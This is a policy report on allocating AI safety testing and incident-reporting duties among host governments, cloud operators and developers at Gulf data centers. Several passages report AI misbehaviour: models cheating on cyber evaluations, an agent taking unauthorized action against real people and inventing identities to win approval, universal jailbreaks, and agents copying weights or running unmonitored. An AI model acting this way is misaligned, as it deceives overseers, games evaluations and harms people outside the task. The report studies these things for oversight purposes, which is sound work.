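# Who should bear AI safety duties in foreign data centers: host governments, US cloud operators or model developers

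## Who owns, runs and uses a foreign AI campus

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialised chips that train and run AI models. Since 2024, American technology companies have agreed to put some very large ones abroad, mainly in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, where companies close to the state supply land, electricity and much of the money. No single party controls such a site. A government rules the territory, one company owns the building, another runs the computers, and often another made the model that runs on them. Lawmakers who want the most capable models tested for danger and accidents reported must therefore decide who has to do this.

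Suppose a model running in Abu Dhabi helps a stranger break into a hospital's network, and patients are harmed. Somebody should have tested the model for that ability before the public could use it, and somebody must now report the incident to an authority soon enough for other hospitals to protect themselves. The owner of the building may never have known which model was running there. The company that runs the computers may have known its customer, but it did not help train the model. The developer knew the model best, but its whole safety staff may be in California. The UAE government has full legal power over the site but may have nobody who could carry out the test.

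The invented case has a real setting. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI, the US developer of the GPT models, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. One covers a system that helps officials check permit and certificate applications against the emirate's rules. The system is already used for food imports, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026), and runs on chips inside the UAE through what OpenAI calls its local inference service. The state oil company ADNOC will also use OpenAI's models on infrastructure of this kind inside the country, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). That article doesn't name the owner of the data centers or the company that runs the servers in them, so two of the parties in the invented case, the owner and the operator, are hard for outsiders to identify in a real one.

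### Training, inference and the four roles

The chips in an AI data center are used mainly for training and inference. In training, a developer passes very large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it performs well. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. In inference, the chips apply the finished model's weights to a customer's request and return an answer. Answering one request takes far fewer chips than training the model, so an operator can spread inference over many sites, each with its own copy of the weights.

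This difference matters a good deal for allocating duties. If a developer trains and tests a model in Texas and then sends the weights to Abu Dhabi, the testing happens under one government and any accident there happens under another. If the developer trains the model in Abu Dhabi, dangerous abilities may first appear there, before the model is released. Fine-tuning is an intermediate activity in which a developer or customer trains a finished model a little further on new data. It can change how the model behaves, so the model in use may differ from the one that was tested.

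Every site has the same four roles. The host government is the state where the data center stands; it grants the permits, and its police and courts can act against anyone on the premises. The facility owner has the land, the building and the power supply. It can lock the doors or cut the electricity, but ownership gives it little information about the software on the machines inside. The cloud operator runs the computing cluster, assigns chips to customers, keeps the accounts and logs, and can shut a customer out. Very large cloud operators, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. The model developer trains the model, controls its weights, and is normally the only party that knows what the model was trained on and how earlier versions behaved in tests.

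Using a model does not by itself give a customer any of these roles, nor does selling chips give one to Nvidia, the US company whose chips fill most of the racks.

### Four arrangements in the Gulf

Who owns, runs and uses a foreign AI campus varies more than the announcements suggest. The fullest public comparison is *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It compares four deals using public documents and press reports.

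The oldest arrangement dates from April 2024, when Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake and a board seat in G42, the leading Emirati AI company. G42 owns the data centers, and Microsoft runs its Azure cloud as a separate enclave inside them. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure and to move key parts of its infrastructure there. A contract between the two companies, which both governments helped to negotiate, sets security terms for the enclave. Chavez notes that the contract does not appear to cover G42 projects outside Azure, or some projects that use Microsoft technology without Microsoft operating it. Different rules can therefore apply to machines in the same company's data centers.

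Stargate UAE is much larger. People often confuse it with the campus around it (The National, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). The UAE-US AI Campus is a master plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centers near Abu Dhabi, and Stargate UAE is its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster. Builders measure data centers by the electricity they draw. At full load, the cluster would use almost three times as much as all data centers in the UAE use today. G42 owns and pays for the cluster, and its subsidiary Khazna probably designed it and is building it. US companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, expect to run the models, software and cloud services. G42 (2025) described the cluster in its announcement as "being built by G42 for OpenAI", which makes OpenAI sound like the intended tenant.

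Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. In May 2025 Humain and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" for training, fine-tuning and running models. AWS is to operate the cloud, and Humain is to build and run language models on it. The partners have not disclosed who will own the buildings or manage them from day to day. Under a separate agreement announced the same month, Nvidia supplies chips and software, beginning with 18,000 GB300 processors for a planned 500-megawatt cluster. Humain owns and operates everything under that agreement, without a US cloud operator.

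The table gives the position in October 2025, after Chavez.

| Arrangement | Host government and facility owner | Cloud operator | Model developer | Public framework for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 | UAE; G42 | Microsoft | Varies; G42 runs its own AI applications on Azure | Contract between the companies, text unpublished |
| Stargate UAE | UAE; G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other US companies (expected) | OpenAI | US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership |
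| AWS–Humain | Saudi Arabia; owner undisclosed | AWS | Humain | None |
| Nvidia–Humain | Saudi Arabia; Humain | Humain | Humain | None |

In two rows of the table, one company has more than one role. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI is both a developer and one of the firms that will operate the systems. A rule requiring "the operator" to check on "the developer" would have OpenAI checking on itself there, unless Oracle took over that part of the work. In the Nvidia clusters, Humain owns the site, runs the computers and trains the models. Apart from the Saudi state, which owns Humain, nobody in that arrangement is both close enough to see a dangerous model and independent of the company that made it.

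G42 has an even wider range of roles, though it fills them through subsidiaries. Khazna builds data centers. Core42, the group's cloud division, also developed Jais, a language model that *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) lists among the country's successes. Inception42 has a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. Depending on the transaction, G42 can be the landlord, the cloud operator, the developer or the intermediary that brings a foreign model to its customers. A statute that named G42 as the responsible party would settle little unless it also specified the role in which G42 was acting.

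G42 is also not clearly separate from the host government. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the company is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. He also chairs the Abu Dhabi council for AI and advanced technology. Abu Dhabi's government departments have been OpenAI customers since November at the latest. An Emirati authority investigating an accident might therefore have to question a company controlled by the national security adviser about a service the government had bought. An honest investigation would still be possible, since states investigate their own railways and hospitals, but these ties weaken any scheme in which the host government is the only check.

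The ownership may also change. G42's right to buy advanced chips without a US license expires in April 2027 unless the company becomes American or the US Commerce Department renews its approval, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Nobody outside the department seems to know what becoming American would require. It could mean registering in a US state, selling a majority to US investors, or placing only the sensitive parts under a separate American board. Emirati officials have indicated that they plan for US investors to own most of G42, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. G42 has said only that it continually assesses its prospects. If the plan goes through, the facility owner at Stargate UAE would be a US company on Emirati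 soil, no longer a foreign landlord with American tenants.

### What the two governments have published

The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, a short text, is the main public document on the UAE campus. It announces the two governments' AI Acceleration Partnership of May 2025. The United States will facilitate closer cooperation, including the launch of the campus's first gigawatt, "while meeting robust US security standards and other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure". A working group, to be formed within 30 days, will implement the commitments, monitor them and assess progress. The other promises concern protecting the technology and making Emirati investment in the United States easier.

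The text does not mention safety testing or incident reporting. The phrase about responsible deployment could cover both, but the text sets no standard for it and names nobody who would have to meet one. A second release, the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), is more specific about what the negotiators had in mind. The UAE commits to stringent measures against diversion, meaning the leakage of chips or computing power to unauthorised users. The two governments will tighten know-your-customer checks, by which an operator finds out who its customers are and who owns them. Only US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers may use the computing power.

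These security measures are meant to keep unauthorized people out. Safety in the sense of the hospital case is a separate matter, because an approved provider can serve a dangerous model to an approved customer from a secure building. Some of the measures could also support safety. Know-your-customer records would help an investigator identify who had used the model, and a working group that already monitors one set of commitments could also monitor safety commitments. The governments would have to agree to that, and they have not publicly done so.

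### How many chips, and for whom

The press reported in 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 100,000 for systems that G42 operates and 400,000 for US companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle, that build there. Chavez presents these numbers as expectations, and the duration and final quantity as uncertain. If the numbers held, a duty on US cloud operators would cover about four-fifths of the new chips in the UAE, but not the fifth that G42 operates.

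In September 2024 the US government had already allowed chips to go to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. The next public step came on 19 November 2025, when the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each (US Commerce Department, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*; date from Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). For G42 this was about a third of the yearly share in the preliminary agreement.

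Both approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement does not describe. The reporting is probably meant to establish where the chips are and who uses them, rather than to disclose incidents. Chavez, writing a month earlier, expected licenses for the Gulf to exclude Chinese technology and personnel and to require logs, audits and access for US inspectors, all of which serve that purpose. The unpublished conditions may go further. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that administers export controls, monitors compliance with the requirements.

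In July 2026 the department dropped the license requirement for G42, Core42 and a list of US companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The quotas of 100,000 and 400,000 now matter much less, because both groups may buy without asking for one. No other state in the Middle East has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, so Humain still needs a license for each purchase.

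Qatar has since received an approval that resembles the reported Emirati split. On 23 November 2026, the United States announced that it would allow the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar. Wilkins reported in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* that up to 200,000 are for data centers owned by American companies and the rest go to QAI, the Qatari state's AI company. The American share is at most two-thirds, compared with four-fifths in the Emirati split. The American companies also own the buildings that house their share, so that part of the deal has no separate local landlord, unlike the UAE deals.

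The division of roles also differs outside the Gulf. A week after the Qatari approval, Nvidia said its partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, which would leave those partners to run the sites. In Europe, governments have pressed for local control of the cloud itself. France has Bleu, a venture with Microsoft, and in Germany the telecommunications company T-Systems works with Google Cloud. Chavez cites both as attempts to make American infrastructure subject to local law. These are general cloud services, much smaller than a Gulf campus, but they give a local partner a role in running American technology, whereas under the Stargate arrangement Americans run the computers in a building that a local company owns.

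### The state of construction, and the war

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a fifth of its first phase, were under construction in the first half of 2026. In February the contractor had put up the structures and was installing the mechanical and electrical systems, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* (2026). In May the Emirati ambassador to Washington said that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived in the country and that the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). A month later, Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional article, gave the date as the third quarter of the year.

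In October, an executive of a state AI company insisted that work had never stopped, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. On 27 October, The National reported that they were still expected before the end of the year, but that actual progress was unclear and everything beyond the first phase was still only planned. As of December 2026, it seems safest to treat the first phase as nearly complete but not yet shown to be in service. The 500-megawatt figure that also appears in accounts of Gulf projects refers to Humain's planned cluster in Saudi Arabia.

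Stargate's delay matters less for allocating duties than it might seem, because a harmful model could run in the country before Stargate opens. OpenAI already serves the Abu Dhabi government from chips in the country, and Microsoft has had a licensed facility there since 2024.

The war with Iran has changed the plans more. After US and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in September AWS still listed its services in the region as disrupted. In April an Iranian military video named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters as a site near Al Dhafra Air Base, where US troops are stationed.

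Emirati officials have responded by rethinking the campus. Four unnamed people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the 5 gigawatts would now probably be spread across a network of data centers around the country instead of a single site of 26 square kilometres. The first phase would go ahead in roughly the same place, with protection against air attack. Officials were also considering underground halls, air defences, and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan.

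Splitting the UAE campus into smaller sites would make the AI work there harder to check. According to The National, large training runs work best when the chips are close together, and splitting clusters can reduce performance. Smaller sites would therefore be used more for inference, so models in the UAE would be more likely to have been trained elsewhere. Inspectors would also have to visit several sites instead of one, some of them underground or behind air defences, and perhaps with military data in the same halls. The UAE seems unlikely to open such a site to a foreign official at short notice, and the United States seems only slightly more likely to do so in its place.

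## What safety testing and incident reporting require

Safety testing and incident reporting each involve several tasks, which require different things: the model's weights, logs of how people used it, knowledge of the customer, control of the power and network, or a person inside the building. Whether a company or government can take on a duty depends on which of these it has. An inspector with full access to the Abu Dhabi campus, for example, could not tell by looking whether anyone had tested the models on its chips, because a rack looks the same whether the model it serves is dangerous or harmless.

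### Testing a model

Most people use "testing" to mean evaluating a model's capabilities before release. Testers give the model tasks that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and record how far it gets. In the hospital case, this test should have revealed the danger. It requires chips, specialists, and either the weights or a version of the model that does not refuse, and it can take a lot of computing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a warning from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, that policymakers may underestimate a model if they rely on low-budget tests and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a score is unreliable until someone has checked how the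 model got it.

Developers run most of these tests themselves and publish the results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. A host government that relies on a system card is trusting the developer's account of the tests.

Models can also be evaluated before a developer's own staff use them, which may be well before the public sees them. By the time staff start working with a model, it can already write code and operate tools on real systems. In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a voluntary guide to this stage, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The agencies advise organizations to assess the risk and have senior leaders accept it before beginning a training run, evaluation or deployment, according to National Law Review's *When the AI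 Agent Goes Off-Script*. Testers at this stage need the same things already described, and somebody must also know that the model exists. If OpenAI trained a model at Stargate UAE, the Emirati authorities would probably learn what it could do only when OpenAI told them.

Safeguard testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse. Others, such as request filters and bans on abusive accounts, are part of the service through which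 customers use the model. If Microsoft serves a model in the UAE behind its own filters, a test the developer ran in California with different filters covers a different set of safeguards.

Outside evaluators do some of this testing, and how much they can find depends on their access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, where an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, from grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internal states and permission to fine-tune it. White-box access gives a full view of the internals. With black-box access alone, safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and limits on the number of requests can leave too little data for a reliable result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training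 data and the developer's internal test results. The developer decides how much access to grant, and it has good reason to be careful because each outsider with deep access is another way the model could leak. RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, held a series of workshops to match types of access to these leak risks.

Developers and customers also change models after release, and some changes call for retesting. In October AISI reported that leaving dangerous data out of training worked as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, whose weights anyone can download, but that fine-tuning might undo it. Protein models are a special case, but the same concern applies to the AWS–Humain zone, where customers are supposed to fine-tune models. New tools and more computing matter too. AISI found that agents' measured abilities changed when it raised the usual caps on computing, even though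 the weights stayed the same. Whoever retests a model has to know about such changes, but sometimes only the customer does.

### What a government tester needs

Two national institutes show what this work requires of a state. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

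By its own account, Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It spent two years building the software for its tests and has published much of it so that others can set up their own institutes. An Emirati or Saudi institute could therefore start with good tools, but it would still have to hire the people. It would also start outside the main international network of testing institutes, which has ten members, including Kenya and Singapore but none from the Gulf (AISI 2026).

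Access to models would be harder to get than software. In September Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and told it that no organization outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back further models until US authorities had tested them. By October AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed", the British AI minister said in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If a close ally with a hundred specialists can lose access for some weeks, a new institute in Abu Dhabi should not count on having it. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can test them without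 permission. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks.

Safety tests can cause incidents. In one of AISI's routine cyber evaluations this year, agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack of this kind. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes what appears to be the same episode, in which the model invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. A host government that opened its own testing institute could also cause incidents, and would need somebody to report them to.

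### Reporting an incident

NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. Reporting is narrower than information sharing, the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Someone has to notice an incident before it can be reported and act on it afterwards.

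The October guide from the three US agencies offers a definition of what to report. In a "control incident", an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits set by whoever runs it. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The hospital case fits neither definition, because a person told the model to attack. Under the guide's definitions it is a cybersecurity incident, with the hospital's network as the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. A reporting duty copied from the guide would miss the case. NIST, the US standards agency, is considering separate guidance on misuse, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

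Detecting an incident requires monitoring at several levels. According to National Law Review's summary, the guide recommends monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. In a Gulf data center, the developer would normally monitor the model and its surrounding software, and the cloud operator would monitor the machine and the network. The first sign that an agent has broken out of its limits may be odd network traffic, while a customer's attempt to get help with an attack may be visible only in the text of the requests, which the developer might see and the operator might not.

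All four roles have some means of stopping a model, from the developer's power to suspend an account to the government's power to order a shutdown. Cutting the electricity is crude because it stops every customer in the hall and erases whatever the machines held in memory, including evidence. According to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. A phone call from a ministry would often come too late, so the power to stop a model has to belong to someone who can automate the shutdown.

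Preserving records means keeping the model's weights, its intermediate versions, network logs and records of actions the system refused to carry out, all stored so that nobody can alter them undetected. The developer holds some of these and the cloud operator holds others, and routine deletion may destroy both sets within weeks.

Notifying an authority takes less equipment than testing, but the sender needs the facts and a named recipient. The US guide refers companies to their existing legal duties, which have their own definitions and deadlines, and invites them to voluntarily send further details to NIST and the National Security Agency. The published US–UAE texts name no recipient for reports of an accident in Abu Dhabi.

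Notifying victims requires knowing who they are. The operator may know which customer was responsible, and the logs may record which outside systems the model reached. The NIST guide covers organizations whose systems an agent only passed through on its way to another target. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guide still leaves victims dangerously exposed. Victims of a model in the Gulf could be in any country, and a hospital in Nairobi, for example, would have no contract with the developer, the operator or the owner.

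Incident investigations rely on evidence that others have preserved. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by the material they can access. The developer typically has the weights and the training history. A company that deploys another firm's model has the logs, the instructions in force and traces of what the agent did. The paper calls this grey-box access, though the term means something different in testing. An outside regulator usually starts with only the model's visible behaviour and needs help from whoever holds the model to look deeper. A law that orders a regulator to investigate achieves little unless it also gives the regulator a right to the material.

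NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities among "model developers, deployers, and users" as future work. The quoted groups do not include data center owners or host governments.

### Which role has what

The table assumes that a different party holds each role and that no law or contract has yet moved anything between them. "Yes" means that the role has what the act requires, and "partly" means that it has some of it.

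| Act | What it requires | Host government | Facility owner | Cloud operator | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation before release | Weights or an unrestricted version; chips; specialists | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Evaluation before internal use | The same, and knowledge that the model exists | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Safeguard testing | The model as customers receive it | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
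| Outside evaluation | Access from the developer; independent specialists | No | No | No | Grants access |
| Retesting after changes | Notice of the change; the changed model | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Detecting | Logs of use; monitoring of machines and network | No | No | Disputed | Partly |
| Stopping | Control of accounts, machines, network or power | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Preserving records | Logs, weights, earlier versions | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
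| Notifying an authority | The facts; a named recipient | Receives | No | Partly | Partly |
| Notifying those harmed | Identity of customer and victims | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Investigating | Weights, logs, customer records, physical entry | Disputed | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The developer can do most safety testing alone, but no single party has all the information needed to report incidents. A law could therefore assign most testing to the developer, while a reporting duty needs rules that require the other parties to share what they know.

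How much an operator can see of a customer's work depends on the service it sells. An operator that rents out bare machines can see how many chips the customer uses and for how long, how much data goes in and out, and who pays. If thousands of chips work together for two months, someone is probably training a large model. But the operator does not know what the model has learned, and cannot easily find out if the customer encrypts its data and keeps the keys. An operator that serves the model itself, as Microsoft does for many Azure customers, could in principle read requests and answers because they pass through its systems, but customers pay partly for a promise that it will not. Abu Dhabi's government, for example, would hardly want an American company reading its officials' requests, even to look for accidents. The table marks this cell as disputed because an operator's access can vary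 from one contract to the next.

A host government's inspector can learn a good deal inside a data center, mostly about hardware. The inspector can count chips and check their serial numbers, compare electricity use with the declared workload, trace the cables that leave the site and question the staff. None of this identifies a model, because the weights are usually encrypted. An inspector who took the drives would need the keys to read them and a team like AISI's to test what was on them. Physical entry is more useful after an accident, when an inspector can confirm that a cluster is off or secure logs that exist only on site before anyone deletes them. The host government's main strength is its power to compel people inside its borders to decrypt what the inspector cannot, provided that someone there has the keys.

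### Safety and chip security

The inspector counts chips to keep them secure, and most of the published Gulf terms are about chip security. Safety duties cover what a model can do and what it has done, regardless of who is using it, so smuggling a rack of chips with no model on it doesn't breach them.

Theft of weights is a harder case. Suppose an intruder copies a model from a cluster in Abu Dhabi and runs it elsewhere. The chips are all still in place, so a hardware audit would find nothing wrong. The developer's capability tests are still valid, and authorities can use them to judge how dangerous the theft is. Its safeguard tests no longer apply, because the thief runs the model without the filters and can fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. Nobody can monitor the copy, cut off access to it or learn whom it has harmed.

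NIST, NSA and CISA treat copying as a control problem too. They advise organizations to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. Theft of the weights by a person is a cybersecurity incident, and if an agent sends them out by itself, that is also a control incident. A reporting rule should cover both, because the result for everyone else is much the same. It should also apply to the operator and the owner, who control the network and physical access, since the developer may not know for some time that a copy exists.

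### Performing, answering and checking

Arguments about who should "do" safety testing often confuse performing a duty, being answerable for it and checking that someone has done it. If a developer's model caused an accident in Microsoft's enclave inside a G42 data center, for example, Microsoft's engineers would save the logs, because the logs are on their machines. The law could make the developer answerable for a complete incident report, so that if the logs were missing, the developer would pay the fine and then recover the money from Microsoft under their contract. An Emirati authority would check the report against its own copy of the logs. All three parties would have a role in the duty, but only the developer, as the answerable party, would be the duty-bearer.

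Existing arrangements often lack one of the three. AISI tests models and shares the findings with developers, but it does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye notes, and it is not accountable to people harmed by a model it tested. In August the British minister defended this voluntary system without ruling out a legal duty, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Companies' own safety policies have the opposite weakness, because each company usually judges whether it has kept its own promises. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include G42, Microsoft and Amazon, so a facility owner and two cloud operators in the Gulf have accepted in writing that dangerous capabilities are partly their concern. That makes it harder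 for them to argue that safety is solely OpenAI's responsibility, but it gives outsiders no way to enforce the policies.

### Three criteria

Any proposal for a duty-bearer has to do reasonably well on enforceability, on the sovereignty objection and on the accountability gap.

A duty is enforceable if an authority can both find a breach and penalize it, and an authority may be able to do only one of these. The UAE could fine the owner of a building on its territory, but without specialists it could not tell a thorough safety test from a careless one. AISI could probably tell the difference, but it cannot fine anyone. Anthropic broke no law when it withheld Mythos 5.1, because access depends on voluntary agreements.

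An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and no party was both obliged and able to prevent or report it. This can happen when the law assigns a duty to a party that lacks the means to carry it out, such as a landlord required to evaluate models. It can also happen when a party has the means but no duty, such as an operator that notices strange traffic leaving a cluster and does not report it. Assigning duties to more parties closes some gaps but can open others if each party assumes that another will report.

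The sovereignty objection is that a rule lets one state govern conduct on another state's territory without its free consent. The UAE might object if the United States ordered an American operator to hand over logs of Emirati officials' requests, and the United States might object if the UAE demanded to supervise tests in California. People will disagree about how free the consent has to be. The UAE accepted American security terms because it wanted the chips, which looks like pressure, but states trade concessions in most agreements and few people would call all of those agreements coerced. It seems reasonable to count a signed agreement as consent to its terms, but not to new duties that one government later reads into it.

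## Which government's law reaches a data center abroad

A government that wants to regulate a data center in another country needs both jurisdiction to prescribe, which is the authority to make rules for certain people or conduct, and jurisdiction to enforce, which is the authority to search, seize, arrest or shut something down. Congress could require every American cloud company to test the models on its machines anywhere in the world. But an American official who inspected a data center in Abu Dhabi without Emirati permission would be breaking international law, even if US law authorized the inspection.

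States have considerable freedom to make rules about conduct abroad but almost none to enforce them there, as Ryngaert explains in *International jurisdiction law*. In its 1927 *Lotus* judgment, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may apply its laws to acts outside its territory unless international law forbids it. The court also held that a state may perform official acts inside another state's territory only if a custom or treaty permits them. States have since become more cautious about relying on the first rule, and in practice they cite a recognised ground, such as territory or nationality, when they regulate conduct abroad.

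Although a government may not enforce its law abroad, it can legally act at home against a company that has staff and money there, to pressure it to comply abroad. For example, a US court could fine Microsoft every day until it produced a log from Abu Dhabi, without any American official entering the UAE. This works only on companies with staff, money or other interests they could lose in the United States. It would work on Microsoft and OpenAI, and much less well on G42, which depends on American chips but has its people and buildings in the UAE.

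### Three grounds for making a rule

If G42 owns a cluster in Abu Dhabi, a US company runs it and a US developer uses it, the territorial principle lets the UAE regulate everything that happens there, whoever does it. The UAE could require tests before a model runs on the cluster, or a report within a day of an accident. Such rules would probably come from the federal authority for AI and data that the UAE announced in June, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). Territory is the least disputed of the three grounds for jurisdiction, partly because the evidence is usually in the host country too.

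Some territorial links are very weak, though. Ryngaert criticises American courts for claiming jurisdiction because an email passed through a US server or a bank cleared a payment in New York, since the people involved could hardly have foreseen it. Inference raises the same problem, because an operator may send a request from Mumbai to Abu Dhabi only because the machines there are idle. If the duty to report depended only on where the chips were, the law that applied would depend on how software routed each request.

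The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. On this basis, the United States can regulate the operator and the developer at this cluster, but not G42. A company normally has the nationality of the country where it is registered, so if the operator worked through an Emirati subsidiary, US law would apply to the parent, which would have to instruct the subsidiary. If G42 became a US company to keep its access to chips, the United States could regulate it on the same basis.

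The effects principle covers conduct abroad that causes harm at home. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary of the law, requires the effect to be substantial or intended to be substantial. If the model in Abu Dhabi helped to shut down a hospital in Nairobi, Kenya could rely on this principle to demand a report from all three companies. Of the three grounds for jurisdiction, this is the most disputed. American and European governments fought over it for decades in competition law, where an export cartel could bring profits to one country by raising prices in another. A developer with customers everywhere could also face well over a hundred reporting laws. Kenya, for its part, could do little to a company that had no business there.

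The table applies the three grounds to this cluster.

| Party | UAE law | US law | Law of another state where harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42, facility owner | Territory; nationality | Effects, if the harm reaches the United States | Effects |
| US cloud operator | Territory | Nationality | Effects |
| US model developer | Territory, for its work on the cluster | Nationality; territory, for tests in the United States | Effects |
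| Who can enforce on the premises | Emirati authorities | Nobody, without Emirati consent | Nobody, without Emirati consent |

The grounds for jurisdiction overlap, and international law does not rank them. A US cloud operator is fully subject to both US law and the host country's law, but only the host country has police where the data center is.

American analysts tend to see the host government's legal reach as a danger. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists jurisdiction as one of four risks, along with theft and sabotage, dependency, and physical attack. A host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or "alter operations", and even a close ally may use them in ways that do not suit the United States. An order to hand over logs may breach a customer's confidentiality, but forced changes to operations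 seem more worrying for safety duties. An order to switch off a filter or stop monitoring one ministry's requests would change the system that the developer had tested.

Brookings leaves the question of which countries have which powers to later papers, so this paper describes a risk but does not show that the UAE has such a power or has used one. Google.org paid for the project, and Google is a hyperscaler with an interest in where governments let it build. The paper usefully adds that the risk will depend on whether a US hyperscaler or a foreign company operates the site, and on what work the machines do there.

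### When two laws conflict

Suppose that Congress required cloud operators to report within 72 hours when a model on their machines attacks an outside system, and that Emirati law made it a crime to disclose requests from government departments. An AI agent that handles permit applications for an Abu Dhabi department breaks into a foreign company's network, and its US cloud operator finds traces of the attack. The police may arrest the operator's staff in Abu Dhabi if it reports the attack, and it faces a US fine if it doesn't.

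In the best-known dispute of this kind, US investigators had a warrant for emails from an account they linked to drug trafficking, but Microsoft refused to hand them over because it kept them in Ireland. A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft. The government complained that it would now have to ask a foreign state for evidence about an American suspect in an American crime, merely because a company had chosen to store the data there. Microsoft warned of a free-for-all in which every country demanded data from any provider it could pressure, as Daskal recounts in *Microsoft Ireland, the CLOUD Act, and International Lawmaking 2.0* (2018).

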